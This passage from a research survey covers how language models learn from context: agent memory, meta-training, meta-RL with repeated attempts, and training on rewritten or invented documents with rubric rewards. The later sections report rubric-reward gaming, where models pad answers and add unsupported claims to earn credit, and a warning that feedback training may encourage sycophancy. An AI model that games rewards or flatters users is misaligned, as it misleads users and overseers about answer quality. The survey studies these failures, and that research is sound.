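The finding holds for reward with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but not in general. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notepad did better on both measures. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 had a larger gain than the full history but a lower reward, because its reward without experience was lower. Some of these differences are also small compared with the noise. In the original paper, the margin of error for GPT-5.4 with its full history was about nine points.

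The best method also depends on the task. In the radio sequence, transmitters go silent for long periods, and the model has to remember all the channels it has detected. GPT-5.4 scored 46.2 out of 90 with its full history and 33.8 with Mem0. On the database questions, where a few facts about the tables help a lot, it scored 13.9 out of 40 with its full history and 17.2 with Mem0. A summary or a search probably does little harm when the useful lessons are few and easy to state.

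The sequences are also short enough to suit the simple method. An assistant that works in the same office for a year will produce more history than fits in its context, and will need some way to choose what to keep. Still, the result is a warning that a memory system can discard what the model needs. Similarly, GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, scored far higher on ARC-AGI-3 when it kept its earlier reasoning.

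A model can retain information without using it well. In the sales sequence, one model concluded that it had overestimated demand for a bed frame in New York and predicted almost no growth for five years. After the next round of feedback, it predicted growth of about 16% a year, based on the latest result rather than all the years of data it had been given. In the survival sequence, another model had been given relevant evidence in earlier studies, but it produced identical estimates for 28 groups of patients because the current study lacked the variables that defined them.

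### What the tests agree on

All four kinds of test show that models can fail even when the context contains the right information. Models also tend to do better when they can reuse information with little change. For example, example sentences helped models with Kalamang more than explanations did, and models learned the layout of a database but almost nothing general about patient survival. Five of the six models in *CLBench-V* also scored lower on learning new knowledge than on applying new information, but this is weaker evidence because of the problems with its datasets.

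Working out a general rule is usually harder than reusing a fact, for people as well, and none of these benchmarks yet has a thorough human comparison, so this pattern alone doesn't show a weakness peculiar to language models. It still matters for writing prompts, because a few worked examples, or rules in a form the model can apply directly, may be more useful than a much longer explanation.

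## How are models trained to learn from examples and feedback?

Developers can make a model better at learning from its context by having it practise. In ordinary fine-tuning, each training item is one question with its answer, such as a film review with the label "positive", and training adjusts the model's weights so that it can answer that kind of question. In meta-training, each item contains several worked examples of a task, a new question of the same kind, and its answer. The task changes from item to item, so no single rule fits them all, and the model has to learn how to find the rule from the examples. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) describes this as the difference between fitting one function and learning how to fit functions.

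At each step, the training program picks a task at random, draws $k+1$ labelled examples from it, and adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\theta(y_{k+1} \mid x_1, y_1, \dots, x_k, y_k, x_{k+1})\right].$$

The average is over tasks and draws of examples. With $k = 0$, meta-training is ordinary fine-tuning on many tasks at once. After meta-training, the weights stay fixed, and the user supplies examples of a new task in the prompt.

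### MetaICL

In *MetaICL*, Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-2 Large, a model with 770 million weights, in this way, with 16 examples per prompt. They split 142 datasets into training and test tasks in seven ways, with no overlap between the two in any split. In one split, they trained the model on 61 tasks with plenty of data and tested it on 26 with little. Training raised its average test score from 38.2 to 43.3. A model trained and tested on the same tasks without examples in the prompt scored 35.6.

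Four other divisions were harder because the test tasks had a different format from the training tasks and required different skills. The table gives average scores before and after meta-training. The channel method picks the label that makes the input most probable.

| Test tasks, all of a kind absent from training | Direct, before | Direct, after | Channel, before | Channel, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
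| Classification | 37.4 | 38.1 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Question answering | 40.1 | 38.5 | 40.8 | 41.9 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 34.0 | 49.0 | 39.9 | 54.6 |
| Whether two sentences mean the same | 33.7 | 33.1 | 45.4 | 52.2 |

With the direct method, practice made the model much better at judging whether one sentence implies another, but it raised the classification score by less than a point and slightly lowered the other two scores. With the channel method, practice raised all four scores, though the one for question answering rose only slightly. So some of what the model learned carried over to new formats, but unevenly.

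One likely reason is that MetaICL kept each dataset's natural labels. A model that sees reviews labelled "positive" and "negative" can recognise the task and ignore which label goes with which review. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, the study that gave models random labels, found that MetaICL depended even less on this pairing than the other models it tested.

### Why arbitrary labels help

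Suppose a model already gives the right label for a review a probability of 0.95 without using the examples in the prompt. Its loss is about 0.07 bits per review, so learning to use the examples can lower the loss only slightly. Suppose instead that the labels are "foo" and "bar", assigned at random in each prompt, and that the instructions are removed. A model that ignores the examples can do no better than give each label a probability of 50%, for a loss of one bit per review. To reduce that loss, it has to infer from the examples what "foo" means in that prompt.

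In *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Google's Flan-PaLM models on 22 classification datasets with the labels replaced in this way. They drew the new labels from about 30,000 numbers, words and strings of letters, and tested the models on 11 other datasets with labels that had not appeared in the tuning. The table shows accuracy before and after tuning. Guessing would score 42.4%.

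| Model size, in weights | Natural labels and instructions | Natural labels only | Instructions only | Neither |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 billion | 63.9 → 57.6 | 61.6 → 54.3 | 42.4 → 58.2 | 44.2 → 52.8 |
| 62 billion | 74.3 → 75.5 | 70.0 → 70.8 | 57.0 → 71.4 | 50.5 → 60.3 |
| 540 billion | 82.2 → 84.4 | 77.4 → 78.8 | 70.7 → 80.0 | 58.1 → 63.6 |

The gains from symbol tuning are largest when the labels have no meaning of their own. But the smallest model lost six or seven points on natural labels, perhaps because the tuning made it rely less on what words normally mean. Symbol tuning also made the models follow swapped labels much more often, though on average they still did little better than chance.

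Arbitrary labels remove only part of the shortcut, since a model that recognises the task only has to learn what the symbols mean. Wei, Hou and colleagues therefore also tested models on tasks such as removing the last item from a list or swapping the 0s and 1s in a string. The tuning data contained nothing like these tasks, and their answers were not labels. Accuracy on the list tasks rose by 18.2 points for the smallest model, 11.1 for the middle one and 3.6 for the largest. This is fairly good evidence of a more general skill, at least in smaller models. PFLM takes the idea of arbitrary labels to its limit by training only on randomly generated sequences.

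### Putting related documents together

Models can also practice learning from context during pretraining. Many documents are shorter than the context window, so developers usually fill it with several unrelated ones, and the earlier documents don't help predict the later ones. *In-context Pretraining* (Shi, Min and colleagues, 2023) changed only the order of the documents, so that related ones appear together. For example, if one document says that the World Cup never paid more than $10 million in prize money before 2022, and the next gives the 2022 prize as $42 million, the model can use the first to predict that the second will describe the prize as the highest so far.

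A retrieval model found the ten nearest neighbours of each of 235 million web documents. A second program then built a path through the collection, moving each time to the most similar neighbour it had not yet visited, and cut the path into contexts of 8,192 tokens. Visiting each document only once was important. When the researchers simply put every document next to its neighbours, popular documents recurred and the models did worse than models trained on documents in random order.

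For models trained on the same text, the new order raised average accuracy from 66.0% to 71.3% on seven classification tasks with 32 examples, and the average reading comprehension score from 37.6% to 43.2%. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the score rose from 28.5% to 32.2% with retrieved passages but stayed at 17.0% without any supporting text. The models had become better at using the text they were given, but had not stored more facts.

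### Learning from a record of learning

Worked examples show a model the right answer, but an agent acting in a game or a computer system often gets only its own attempts and a score for each. Models not trained for this make poor use of the scores. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) had Qwen-3.5-9B retry coding problems and simulated science tasks with its earlier attempts and their scores in the prompt. The model improved, but it improved almost as much when the researchers reversed, randomised or removed the scores.

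Showing the model its earlier programs mainly made it repeat them. The share of its outputs that matched a program in the prompt rose from 16.3% to 34.3%, and without scores, repetition increased more for the worst program than for the best. Adding the true scores shifted the model only slightly towards better programs. The tests used small and mid-sized models, with raw records and no written reflection, so the finding may not hold for the strongest agents. It suggests that putting a record of a model's trials in its context doesn't necessarily make it learn by trial and error.

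Algorithm distillation trains a network on another learner's progress. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, ran an ordinary reinforcement-learning program on many small tasks and saved everything it did, from its first clumsy attempts to its last good ones. They then trained a transformer to predict the learner's next action by reducing

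$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{n}\sum_{t} \log p_\theta\big(a_t^{(n)} \mid h_{t-1}^{(n)}, o_t^{(n)}\big),$$

where $a_t^{(n)}$ is the learner's action at step $t$ of task $n$, $o_t^{(n)}$ is what it observed just before, and $h_{t-1}^{(n)}$ is its whole history of observations, actions and rewards up to then. Because the learner keeps improving, the transformer can predict its later actions well only if it works out from the history what a slightly better player would do next.

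In one test, an agent had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door in a room of 81 squares, which allows 6,561 combinations. Training included fewer than 2,000 of these, yet the transformer became nearly optimal on combinations that were mostly new, without any change to its weights. It also needed less experience than the program it had been trained to imitate. A transformer trained only on expert play failed to explore in most of the tests, presumably because an expert already knows where the key is and doesn't search for it. For the method to work well, the context had to span two to four attempts, which is a serious limit when each attempt is long. The networks were also trained from scratch and only in very small environments.

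### Rewarding success over several attempts

In meta-reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at the same task with its earlier attempts in context, and the reward covers the whole series. This method doesn't require recordings of a learner. *Connect the Dots* (2026) explains that an early version from 2016, called RL², carried information between attempts in the hidden state of a recurrent network. A language model can carry that information in its context instead.

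Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, applied this to language-model agents with a method called LaMer. After a failed attempt, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong and tries again. The credit for an action at step $t$ of attempt $n$ is

$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1} \gamma^{\,m-n} g_0^{(m)}.$$

Here $g_t^{(n)}$ is the reward from the rest of that attempt, $g_0^{(m)}$ is the reward from a later attempt $m$, and $N$ is the number of attempts, numbered from 0. The factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later attempts.

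Suppose the model has two attempts at a task and uses the second only if the first fails. A safe opening succeeds 30% of the time but gives the model no new information, so the second attempt also succeeds 30% of the time. An exploratory opening succeeds only 10% of the time, but it reveals enough to raise the second attempt's success rate to 80%. Training that rewards only the first attempt favours the safe opening, 0.3 to 0.1. If success on the second attempt is discounted by $\gamma = 0.6$, the safe opening is worth $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.43$ and the exploratory one is worth $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.53$. With $\gamma = 0.2$, the safe opening is again worth more.

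Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on Sokoban (a box-pushing game), Minesweeper and a simulated web shop. The table compares LaMer with the best ordinary reinforcement learning method they tried, by the share of tasks solved within one or three attempts. Under ordinary training, the model normally had no record of its earlier attempts, so the third column of figures, where that record is added, is the fairer comparison.

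| Task | Ordinary, one attempt | Ordinary, three | Ordinary with record, three | LaMer, one | LaMer, three |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sokoban | 41.6% | 44.1% | 47.9% | 42.4% | 55.9% |
| Minesweeper | 52.0% | 55.1% | 60.4% | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| Web shop | 73.4% | 75.2% | 74.0% | 67.8% | 89.1% |

On Minesweeper and the web shop, LaMer did worse on the first attempt and much better by the third, as expected of a model that explores first. Ordinary training would be the better choice for a task that allows only one try. LaMer also took about twice as long to train, because its attempts have to run one after another.

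These scores don't prove that the model learned from its failures. LaMer's play was more varied, and variety alone helps when any of three attempts can succeed. If all Minesweeper boards were equally hard, three independent attempts with a 44.1% chance of success each would solve about 83% of them. Boards vary in difficulty, so the actual rate would be lower, but some of the gain may still come from having several chances rather than from learning.

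LaMer also did well on new tasks. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of housework, the model trained on jobs such as cleaning or heating an object and putting it away. It then succeeded 81.0% of the time at cooling an object, compared with 58.1% after ordinary training, and 50.2% of the time at placing two objects, compared with 36.0%. Cooling an object is a lot like heating one, though, so the model only had to transfer what it had learned to a similar task.

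### One maze in three attempts

In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether training transfers to less similar tasks. They trained Qwen3 models on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack, and tested them on mazes and Mastermind. Their method, ORBIT, gives the model three attempts at each task and bases the reward on how many succeed.

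In one of the test mazes, the model could see only the squares next to it. The attempts went as follows:

1. It went up three times, then right and down, and got stuck.
2. It went down instead and explored the bottom corridor, which led it round in a loop.
3. It began by summarising both failures. At a junction where it had earlier gone up, it wrote "This time, I will explore right instead", and this route reached the goal.

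It wrote this summary without being told to. If this had been a training task, the series would have earned one point for its one success. The program compares each series with others on the same task. If four series earned 1, 1, 0 and 0 points, the first two would be above the average of 0.5, so training would make every choice in them more likely, including the early explorations that failed.

On the third attempt, the 8-billion-weight model trained with ORBIT solved 55% of mazes, compared with 45% after ordinary reinforcement learning on the same games and 22% before training. On Mastermind, it solved 59%, compared with 21% after ordinary training and 27% before training. Unlike LaMer's scores, these count only the third attempt, so variety can't inflate them in the same way, and they rose with each attempt. Mastermind is weaker evidence of transfer because Wordle, one of the training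 games, also involves guessing a hidden sequence from hints about each guess. Mazes are much less like the training games, and ORBIT's lead over ordinary training there was 10 points. Ordinary training also produced most of the increase in exploration. After one failure in a maze, the model visited an average of 4.1 new squares with ordinary training, 4.7 with ORBIT and 1.6 before training.

Later methods vary what counts as success. *MAGE* (2026) has agents play a series of games against the same opponent and bases the reward on the final game, so earlier losses don't reduce it. *Connect the Dots* trains a model both to solve tasks in an environment and to update its own context about that environment.

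### Feedback in words

In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Klissarov, Cook and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained models to use written corrections, which contain more information than a score. A student model attempts a mathematics problem. If it fails, a teacher model that can see the solution comments on the mistake without giving the answer away, and the student tries again. The student gets a reward if it reaches the right answer within the allowed number of turns. The teacher can be a copy of the same model, because its advantage comes from having the solution in its prompt. Checks flagged the teacher for revealing the answer in about 0.3% of cases.

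Before this training, Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes repeated a wrong answer unchanged after a precise correction. Afterwards, it nearly matched the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on a set of hard applied mathematics problems with feedback. Ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers, by contrast, barely improved Flash's use of feedback. Google has since replaced both models, but the comparison between the two training methods is still informative.

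### Does the training teach only a format?

The evidence is mixed on whether all this practice teaches a model how to learn or only how a certain kind of prompt works, such as a list of pairs or a conversation with a teacher. MetaICL's weak results with the direct method support the second possibility, but Klissarov and colleagues' transfer tests count against it. Training on mathematics alone raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores with a teacher's help from 33.3% to 37.0% on programming problems, from 20.5% to 23.6% on ARC-AGI puzzles and from 42% to 56% on linguistic puzzles. Ordinary reinforcement learning changed none of these scores by more than a point.

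The test conversations with a teacher had the same format as those in training and differed only in subject, so the researchers also tried ten tasks with no teacher, including poker, mazes and sorting words into hidden groups. The average score rose from 46.9 to 51.7, with gains of 12.5 points on mazes and 19 on word groups. The training format alone can't explain these gains, because the tasks didn't share it. Two scores fell, including the one for editing code, which dropped from 21.3 to 18.7.

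In *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*, Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026) trained one model to read another's attempts at tasks and write instructions for future tasks of the same type. The trained model could have done well on the task types used in training by memorising good instructions and ignoring the attempts, so they tested it on other types. It beat an untrained version on most of them, and sometimes helped in quite different environments.

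The models may have learned something simpler than a general ability to learn, such as the habit of not repeating an answer that has just failed. This habit is useful in mathematics, mazes and word games, and the untrained models often lacked it. It uses the context, but much less than working out the rules of an unfamiliar game does. In Klissarov and colleagues' training, the teacher always had the right solution, so the student had little reason to learn when to reject a correction. They warn that this training might encourage sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong.

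## How are models trained to learn from documents?

Developers train models to learn from documents by giving them practice, as they do for learning from examples. Each training item contains a document, a question about it and a good answer. A stronger model, the teacher, usually writes the answers, and the model in training, the student, learns to imitate them. The public web is the obvious source of documents, but the teacher was probably pretrained on much of it. The teacher can then answer from memory, so the student practices recalling facts rather than reading.

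*Learning to Learn from Context*, by the AllSpark Team, gives an example of a model drafting an answer from memory before checking the document. The team asked Qwen3.8-2.4T, a model with 2.4 trillion weights, a question about the title page of RFC 6979, a 2013 technical memo on digital signatures. The model's reasoning trace, the text it writes while working towards an answer, shows that it drafted the author, date and category from memory and only then turned to the first page.

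One remedy is to change details in real documents so that the teacher can't answer correctly from memory. Another is to have a model invent new documents.

### Changing what the teacher remembers

The AllSpark Team's pipeline changes real documents. It works in five steps:

1. The team collects 3,515 public documents, including technical standards, company filings, court opinions and rulebooks, with a preference for recent ones.
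2. A language model, GLM-5.2, rewrites each document with new names and numbers, renumbers the sections and shuffles the lists.
3. GLM-5.2 writes up to three questions about each rewritten document. Each question has at least seven rubrics, and at least five of those must cite specific values from the document.
4. The teacher answers each question with the rewritten document, and again without it, doing its best from memory.
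5. A judge works out the share of rubrics that each answer meets, $p_+$ with the document and $p_-$ without it.

The pipeline admits a sample only if

$$p_+ \ge 0.60, \qquad p_- \le 0.30, \qquad p_+ - p_- \ge 0.40.$$

The teacher met 17% of the rubrics for a question about a rewritten technical standard without seeing the document. The pipeline would admit this sample if the answer with the document met at least 60%, since the difference would then be at least 43 points. It would reject the question about the original RFC 6979 regardless of the answer with the document, because the teacher met every rubric about content from memory. The third condition matters only when $p_+$ is between 0.60 and 0.70. For example, if the teacher meets 13 of a question's 20 rubrics with the document and 6 without it, the rates are 65% and 30%. The sample passes the first two conditions but fails the third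 because the difference is only 35 points.

The limit on $p_-$ is above zero because some rubrics test format or tone, which the teacher can get right without the document. About a third of the samples fail the check at first. GLM-5.2 writes a new question and rubrics for each of these, and the pipeline discards any sample that fails again. This leaves 9,625 samples.

The student trains on the teacher's trace and answer exactly as the teacher wrote them. The team found that unedited traces worked better than polished ones, even though some of the answers miss up to 40% of their rubrics. Rewriting the documents also makes the traces more useful to imitate. When working from the rewritten standard, the teacher referred to its sections 39 times. The median trace was 4,000 tokens long for rewritten documents, compared with 2,600 for a sample of 320 unchanged ones.

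### How much the student improved

The team fine-tuned the student model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion weights, on answers from Qwen3.8-2.4T. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, using the share of rubrics met as the reward.

| Training | CL-bench | CL-bench Life |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 13.7% | 8.4% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 16.9% | 9.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 22.8% | 12.6% |
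| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 24.6% | 13.8% |

The student's final score on CL-bench is about the same as its teacher's 23.9%, though the teacher is nearly 70 times larger. Reinforcement learning alone achieved much less than fine-tuning. The team suggests this is because the untrained student rarely wrote an answer good enough to reinforce. After fine-tuning, reinforcement learning added 1.8 points, not much more than chance could produce on a test of this size.

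Most of the gain from fine-tuning came from the first 1,000 samples, which raised the score to 20.2%. The other 8,625 added 2.6 points. This suggests that the student mainly learned how to work through a document, which took relatively few demonstrations. The score was still rising at the end, though, so more data might help.

The check on $p_+$ and $p_-$ seems to help a little. With 3,000 samples and GLM-5.2 as the teacher, the student scored 19.2% after training on samples that had passed the check and 17.8% after training on unchecked samples, a difference of 27 tasks between two training runs. The unchecked samples still raised the score by four points, but about two thirds of them would have passed the check, and all of them used rewritten documents. The team did not report training a student on the original documents, so we don't know how much of the gain depends on rewriting.

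### Why the strongest teacher didn't produce the best student

The team also trained students on answers that two other teachers gave to the same questions. The table shows scores and median reasoning trace lengths on CL-bench after fine-tuning.

| Teacher | Teacher's score | Student's score | Teacher's trace, in tokens | Student's trace, in tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Kimi-K3 | 27.0% | 19.7% | 3,764 | 4,109 |
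| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 23.9% | 22.8% | 7,850 | 7,626 |
| GLM-5.2 | 20.9% | 19.8% | 2,821 | 2,936 |

Kimi-K3 was the best of the three teachers at the tasks, but its student did no better than GLM-5.2's. The students copied the length of their teachers' reasoning, and the AllSpark Team argues that Kimi-K3's student learned to be brief without learning to accomplish as much as its teacher did in a short trace.

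In one task, which both teachers had passed, the model plays a grumpy neighbour who is helping to install a doorbell and must gruffly turn away personal questions. The user has lost a screw and asks whether the neighbour has one at home. Kimi-K3's student reasoned for 155 tokens, missed that the question was personal and told the user to look in the box. Qwen's student went through the rules one by one in 408 tokens and answered correctly.

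Length can't be the whole explanation, because Kimi-K3's student reasoned for longer than GLM-5.2's and scored no higher. Qwen3.8-2.4T also belongs to the same family as the student, which may make its style easier to imitate. Reinforcement learning then removed most of the difference on CL-bench, where GLM-5.2's student rose to 24.5%. But on CL-bench Life, that student scored 9.1%, well below the 13.8% that Qwen's student scored.

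### Did the student learn to read?

The AllSpark Team sorted CL-bench's contexts by origin and found that the student gained less on tasks about public documents than on the others. If the training had mainly improved recall, the student should have gained most on the tasks about public documents.

| Origin of the context | Tasks | Before training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
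|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Public documents, some of them modified | 836 | 9.0% | 12.2% | 14.1% |
| Fictional or unclear | 1,063 | 17.5% | 31.1% | 32.9% |

About four fifths of the additional tasks that the student solved had fictional contexts, which is good evidence that it got better at using the context. The team calls the result surprising, but the rewritten documents resembled the fictional contexts in that they were also full of invented names and numbers.

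The comparison can't separate the effect of fiction from that of difficulty. The student was nearly twice as good on fictional contexts before training, so the tasks about public documents are probably harder for other reasons. *MemoReason* (2026) avoids this problem by building a factual and a fictitious version of each document from the same template, with the same questions. Models do worse on its fictitious versions. Testing a student on such pairs before and after training would show more clearly what it had learned.

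### Documents that a model invents

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-CoT*, had language models write the documents. Their prompts ask for invented but plausible material, such as a rule system with exceptions and priorities, or a set of measurements from which a reader can infer a hidden law. The final dataset has 705 documents and 4,179 questions. Six teachers answered each question, and a three-stage process turned their answers into training data:

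1. The teacher picks out the rules, definitions and constraints that matter for the question, and only then applies them.
2. A judge checks the trace and answer against rubrics and a reference answer that the teacher can't see. If the attempt fails, the teacher sees one of the rubrics it missed and tries again, up to five times.
3. From the traces that pass, the program selects the one that the student should find easiest to learn from.

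The third stage combines two scores. The first measures how evenly the difficulty is spread over the trace. If $d_j$ is the student's average loss on the tokens of step $j$, then

$$S_{\text{step}} = -\operatorname{Var}(d_1, \dots, d_n).$$

Two traces might have difficulties of 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9, and of 0.2, 0.3 and 2.5. Their averages are equal, but the second has a jump at the end that a small model may not be able to follow, so it gets a lower score. The second score measures how much the trace $y$ helps the student predict the reference answer $a$ from the context $c$ and question $q$:

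$$S_\Delta = \operatorname{PPL}(a \mid c, q) - \operatorname{PPL}(a \mid c, q, y).$$

PPL is perplexity, which is lower when the student assigns the answer a higher probability. The program rescales both scores to run from 0 to 1, then selects the trace with the highest value of $0.4\,S_{\text{step}} + 0.6\,S_\Delta$.

Jin and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on the results and compared them with models trained on the same questions in other ways. The table shows their scores on CL-bench.

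| Training | Qwen3.5-4B | Llama3.2-3B |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 9.06% | 3.04% |
| Reference answers without reasoning | 9.32% | 4.25% |
| Traces from a teacher that saw the answer | 8.59% | 2.71% |
| Context-CoT | 12.85% | 7.57% |

The gain of 3.79 points for Qwen3.5-4B doesn't match the paper's significance test. In that test, the model solved 143 tasks only after training and 83 only before it, a net gain of 60 of 1,899 tasks, or 3.16 points. A gain of 3.79 points would require 72 tasks. The scores for the four categories, weighted by their number of tasks, match the larger figure, so the test's counts may come from a different run or omit some tasks. Either gain is too large to attribute to chance. For comparison, *ContextGuard* (2026), a procedure in which a model audits its own answers, raised the same model's score from 9.64% to 13.85%.

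Jin and colleagues conclude that showing the teacher the answer can do harm, because the teacher then justifies a known answer instead of deriving it from the context. That is plausible, but their evidence for harm is weak. The drop of 0.47 points for Qwen3.5-4B amounts to about nine tasks. The comparison also changed the teacher. DeepSeek-R1 wrote all the traces based on a known answer, while Context-CoT chose among traces from six other models. The worse result may therefore be due to DeepSeek-R1 or to the lack of selection.

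Removing one stage at a time gives somewhat better evidence about the method. The score was 12.85% with every stage, 11.07% without the hidden rubrics, 11.38% without selecting traces for the student, and 12.14% without extracting rules separately.

### Are invented documents good enough?

The two projects report different results from training on model-written documents. The AllSpark Team found these documents simple and repetitive, and reports that training on them improved models little, but gives no figures. Context-CoT used only model-written documents and improved both of its student models, so training on them can help.

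It is not yet clear whether real documents work better. The AllSpark student gained more, but it was almost nine times the size of Qwen3.5-4B and trained on its data three times instead of once. It also had five times as many documents and a different teacher. A fair test would train the same student on answers from the same teacher and change only the documents.

Training on invented documents may help least with tasks that require discovering a rule. Qwen3.5-4B gained 5.3 points on domain knowledge but only 1.3 on discovery and simulation. Jin and colleagues suggest that imitating a trace teaches a model how to find and apply facts, but not how to infer a rule from many observations. The discovery and simulation category has only 199 tasks, so the difference could be partly due to chance.

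### What a rubric reward encourages

In the AllSpark Team's reinforcement learning, an answer that meets 15 of 16 rubrics gets a reward of 0.94, although CL-bench would count it as a failure. Partial credit lets the student learn from imperfect answers. It also encourages the student to write more, because an extra sentence may satisfy another rubric and rarely lowers the reward. After reinforcement learning, the student's answers were longer, and it failed rubrics about avoiding hallucination (unsupported statements) about 2% more often.

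The team tried two changes to the reward. The first gave half the weight to meeting every rubric:

$$R = \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i + (1-\alpha)\prod_{i=1}^{N} r_i, \qquad \alpha = 0.5,$$

where $r_i$ is 1 if the answer meets rubric $i$ and 0 otherwise. The answer that meets 15 of 16 rubrics now earns 0.47, and a complete one earns 1. The other change kept the original reward but reduced it for reasoning traces above 8,000 tokens, down to nothing at 16,000.

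| Reward | CL-bench | Median trace, in tokens | Median answer, in tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (fine-tuning only) | 22.8% | 7,626 | 1,492 |
| Share of rubrics met | 24.6% | 10,481 | 2,569 |
| Half for meeting every rubric | 22.8% | 14,398 | 2,116 |
| Share of rubrics met, with length penalty | 20.9% | 4,012 | 1,754 |

The mixed reward is closer to how CL-bench scores answers, but it did not improve on fine-tuning, perhaps because the student wrote complete answers too rarely to learn from them. The length penalty shortened the traces but left the student worse than before reinforcement learning, so at least some of the long reasoning seems to have been useful.

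Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the conflict between completeness and accuracy in *From Refuse to Richness*. They trained Qwen3-4B on 4,000 prompts, half of them with documents, and changed only the reward between versions. One version rewarded answers in which the document or reliable knowledge supported every sentence. Another rewarded answers for the share of required points they covered. A third combined these two rewards and added a small one for beating the original model's answer in a direct comparison.

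| Reward | Fully supported answers | Rubric coverage | Claims per answer | CL-bench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 | 12.6% |
| Support only | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 | 9.0% |
| Rubrics only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 | 15.9% |
| Combined | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 | 13.6% |

A model learns to say less if it is rewarded only for avoiding unsupported claims, and more if it is rewarded only for coverage. The combined reward improved every measure over the untrained model, but kept less than a third of the gain that rubrics alone produced on CL-bench. With a second model, based on Llama, the combined reward did about as well on CL-bench as rubrics alone.

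The rubric-trained model may be more reliable than the fall in fully supported answers suggests. One unsupported sentence fails an answer, and this model made more than twice as many claims. If claims were independent, a pass rate of 21.4% for answers with 16 claims would imply that about 91% of claims were supported. At that rate, only about 3% of answers with 36 claims would pass, but 9.7% of this model's answers did. Its individual claims may therefore have been no worse than before, although a reader would still find more errors in each answer.

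In some fields, the added material does more harm. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that rubric training for medical consultations raised coverage by five points and lowered the appropriateness of the answers by 28. Two judge models that saw no rubrics preferred the untrained model's answers, one in about two thirds of comparisons and the other in nearly all. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a better judge doesn't solve the problem if the rubrics leave out important faults. *LongTraceRL* (2026) gives rubric credit only when the final answer is correct. This stops a model from earning rubric credit with a wrong answer, but it requires questions with a definite answer.

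Training with rubrics can improve answers without making them longer. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning*, trained Kimi-K2.7 on 1,465 tasks that experts wrote about real professional documents. Their reward subtracts points for likely mistakes that the question doesn't mention. On 100 separate tasks, the share of answers that met every rubric rose from 11.0% to 24.5%, while the average output stayed at about 9,800 tokens. The penalties may have helped, but the researchers did not test the reward without them.

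Most of that gain came from reinforcement learning, unlike in the AllSpark Team's work. A first round of training on a teacher's judgments raised the score only to 13.0%. But the teacher was the same model with written feedback on an earlier attempt added to its prompt, so the student had no stronger model to imitate.

### Rubrics without experts

Writing rubrics by hand is slow, and reinforcement learning needs thousands of them. *ARES* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to turn each document into a question, a reference answer and a rubric in a single step. This produced 101,847 questions with about 11 criteria each. Each criterion has a weight, which is negative if the criterion describes a common mistake.

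After reinforcement learning with these rubrics, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 52.7 on seven benchmarks, compared with 49.7 after fine-tuning on the reference answers. Training with a fixed rubric of general criteria, such as accuracy and clarity, gave 51.8, so writing a rubric for every question added only 0.9 points on average. The gain was larger for instruction following, at 9.2 points, because what counts as a good answer there varies by question.

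However, ARES trains a different ability from context learning. Its questions must be answerable without the document, which is the opposite of what the AllSpark Team's check requires. The results support the idea that models can write useful rubrics, but they don't show whether ARES makes a model better at learning from documents.

### Following the document when it contradicts memory

The AllSpark Team changes facts so that the teacher has to read the document. Faithfulness training also uses changed facts, to teach the model to follow a document that contradicts its stored knowledge. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) took facts from the database Wikidata and had GPT-4o write a passage and a question about each one. Some passages state the answer plainly, some require several steps of reasoning, and some are mixed with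 passages about other facts. The rest replace the true answer with a similar but false one, and the model is rewarded only if it gives the false answer.

A program can easily check a short answer such as "Japan", but not a paragraph. When the researchers rewarded only short answers, the model began copying fragments of the passage even when the task called for full sentences. So they had the model write both a short answer and a long one. They scored the long answer by replacing the passage with it and checking whether the model could still answer the question correctly. The total reward is the sum of this score, the score for the short answer and a score for the right format.

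With 10,000 such questions, Si and colleagues raised the average accuracy of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights from 57.4% to 73.6% across 11 datasets. They emphasize a larger gain of 22.6 points, but that figure uses exact matches for several of the datasets and partly reflects better formatting. On one set of factual questions, exact matches rose by 71 points while accuracy rose by 26. On a test with passages that contradict common knowledge, where exact wording isn't an issue, accuracy rose from 52.0% to 74.6%.

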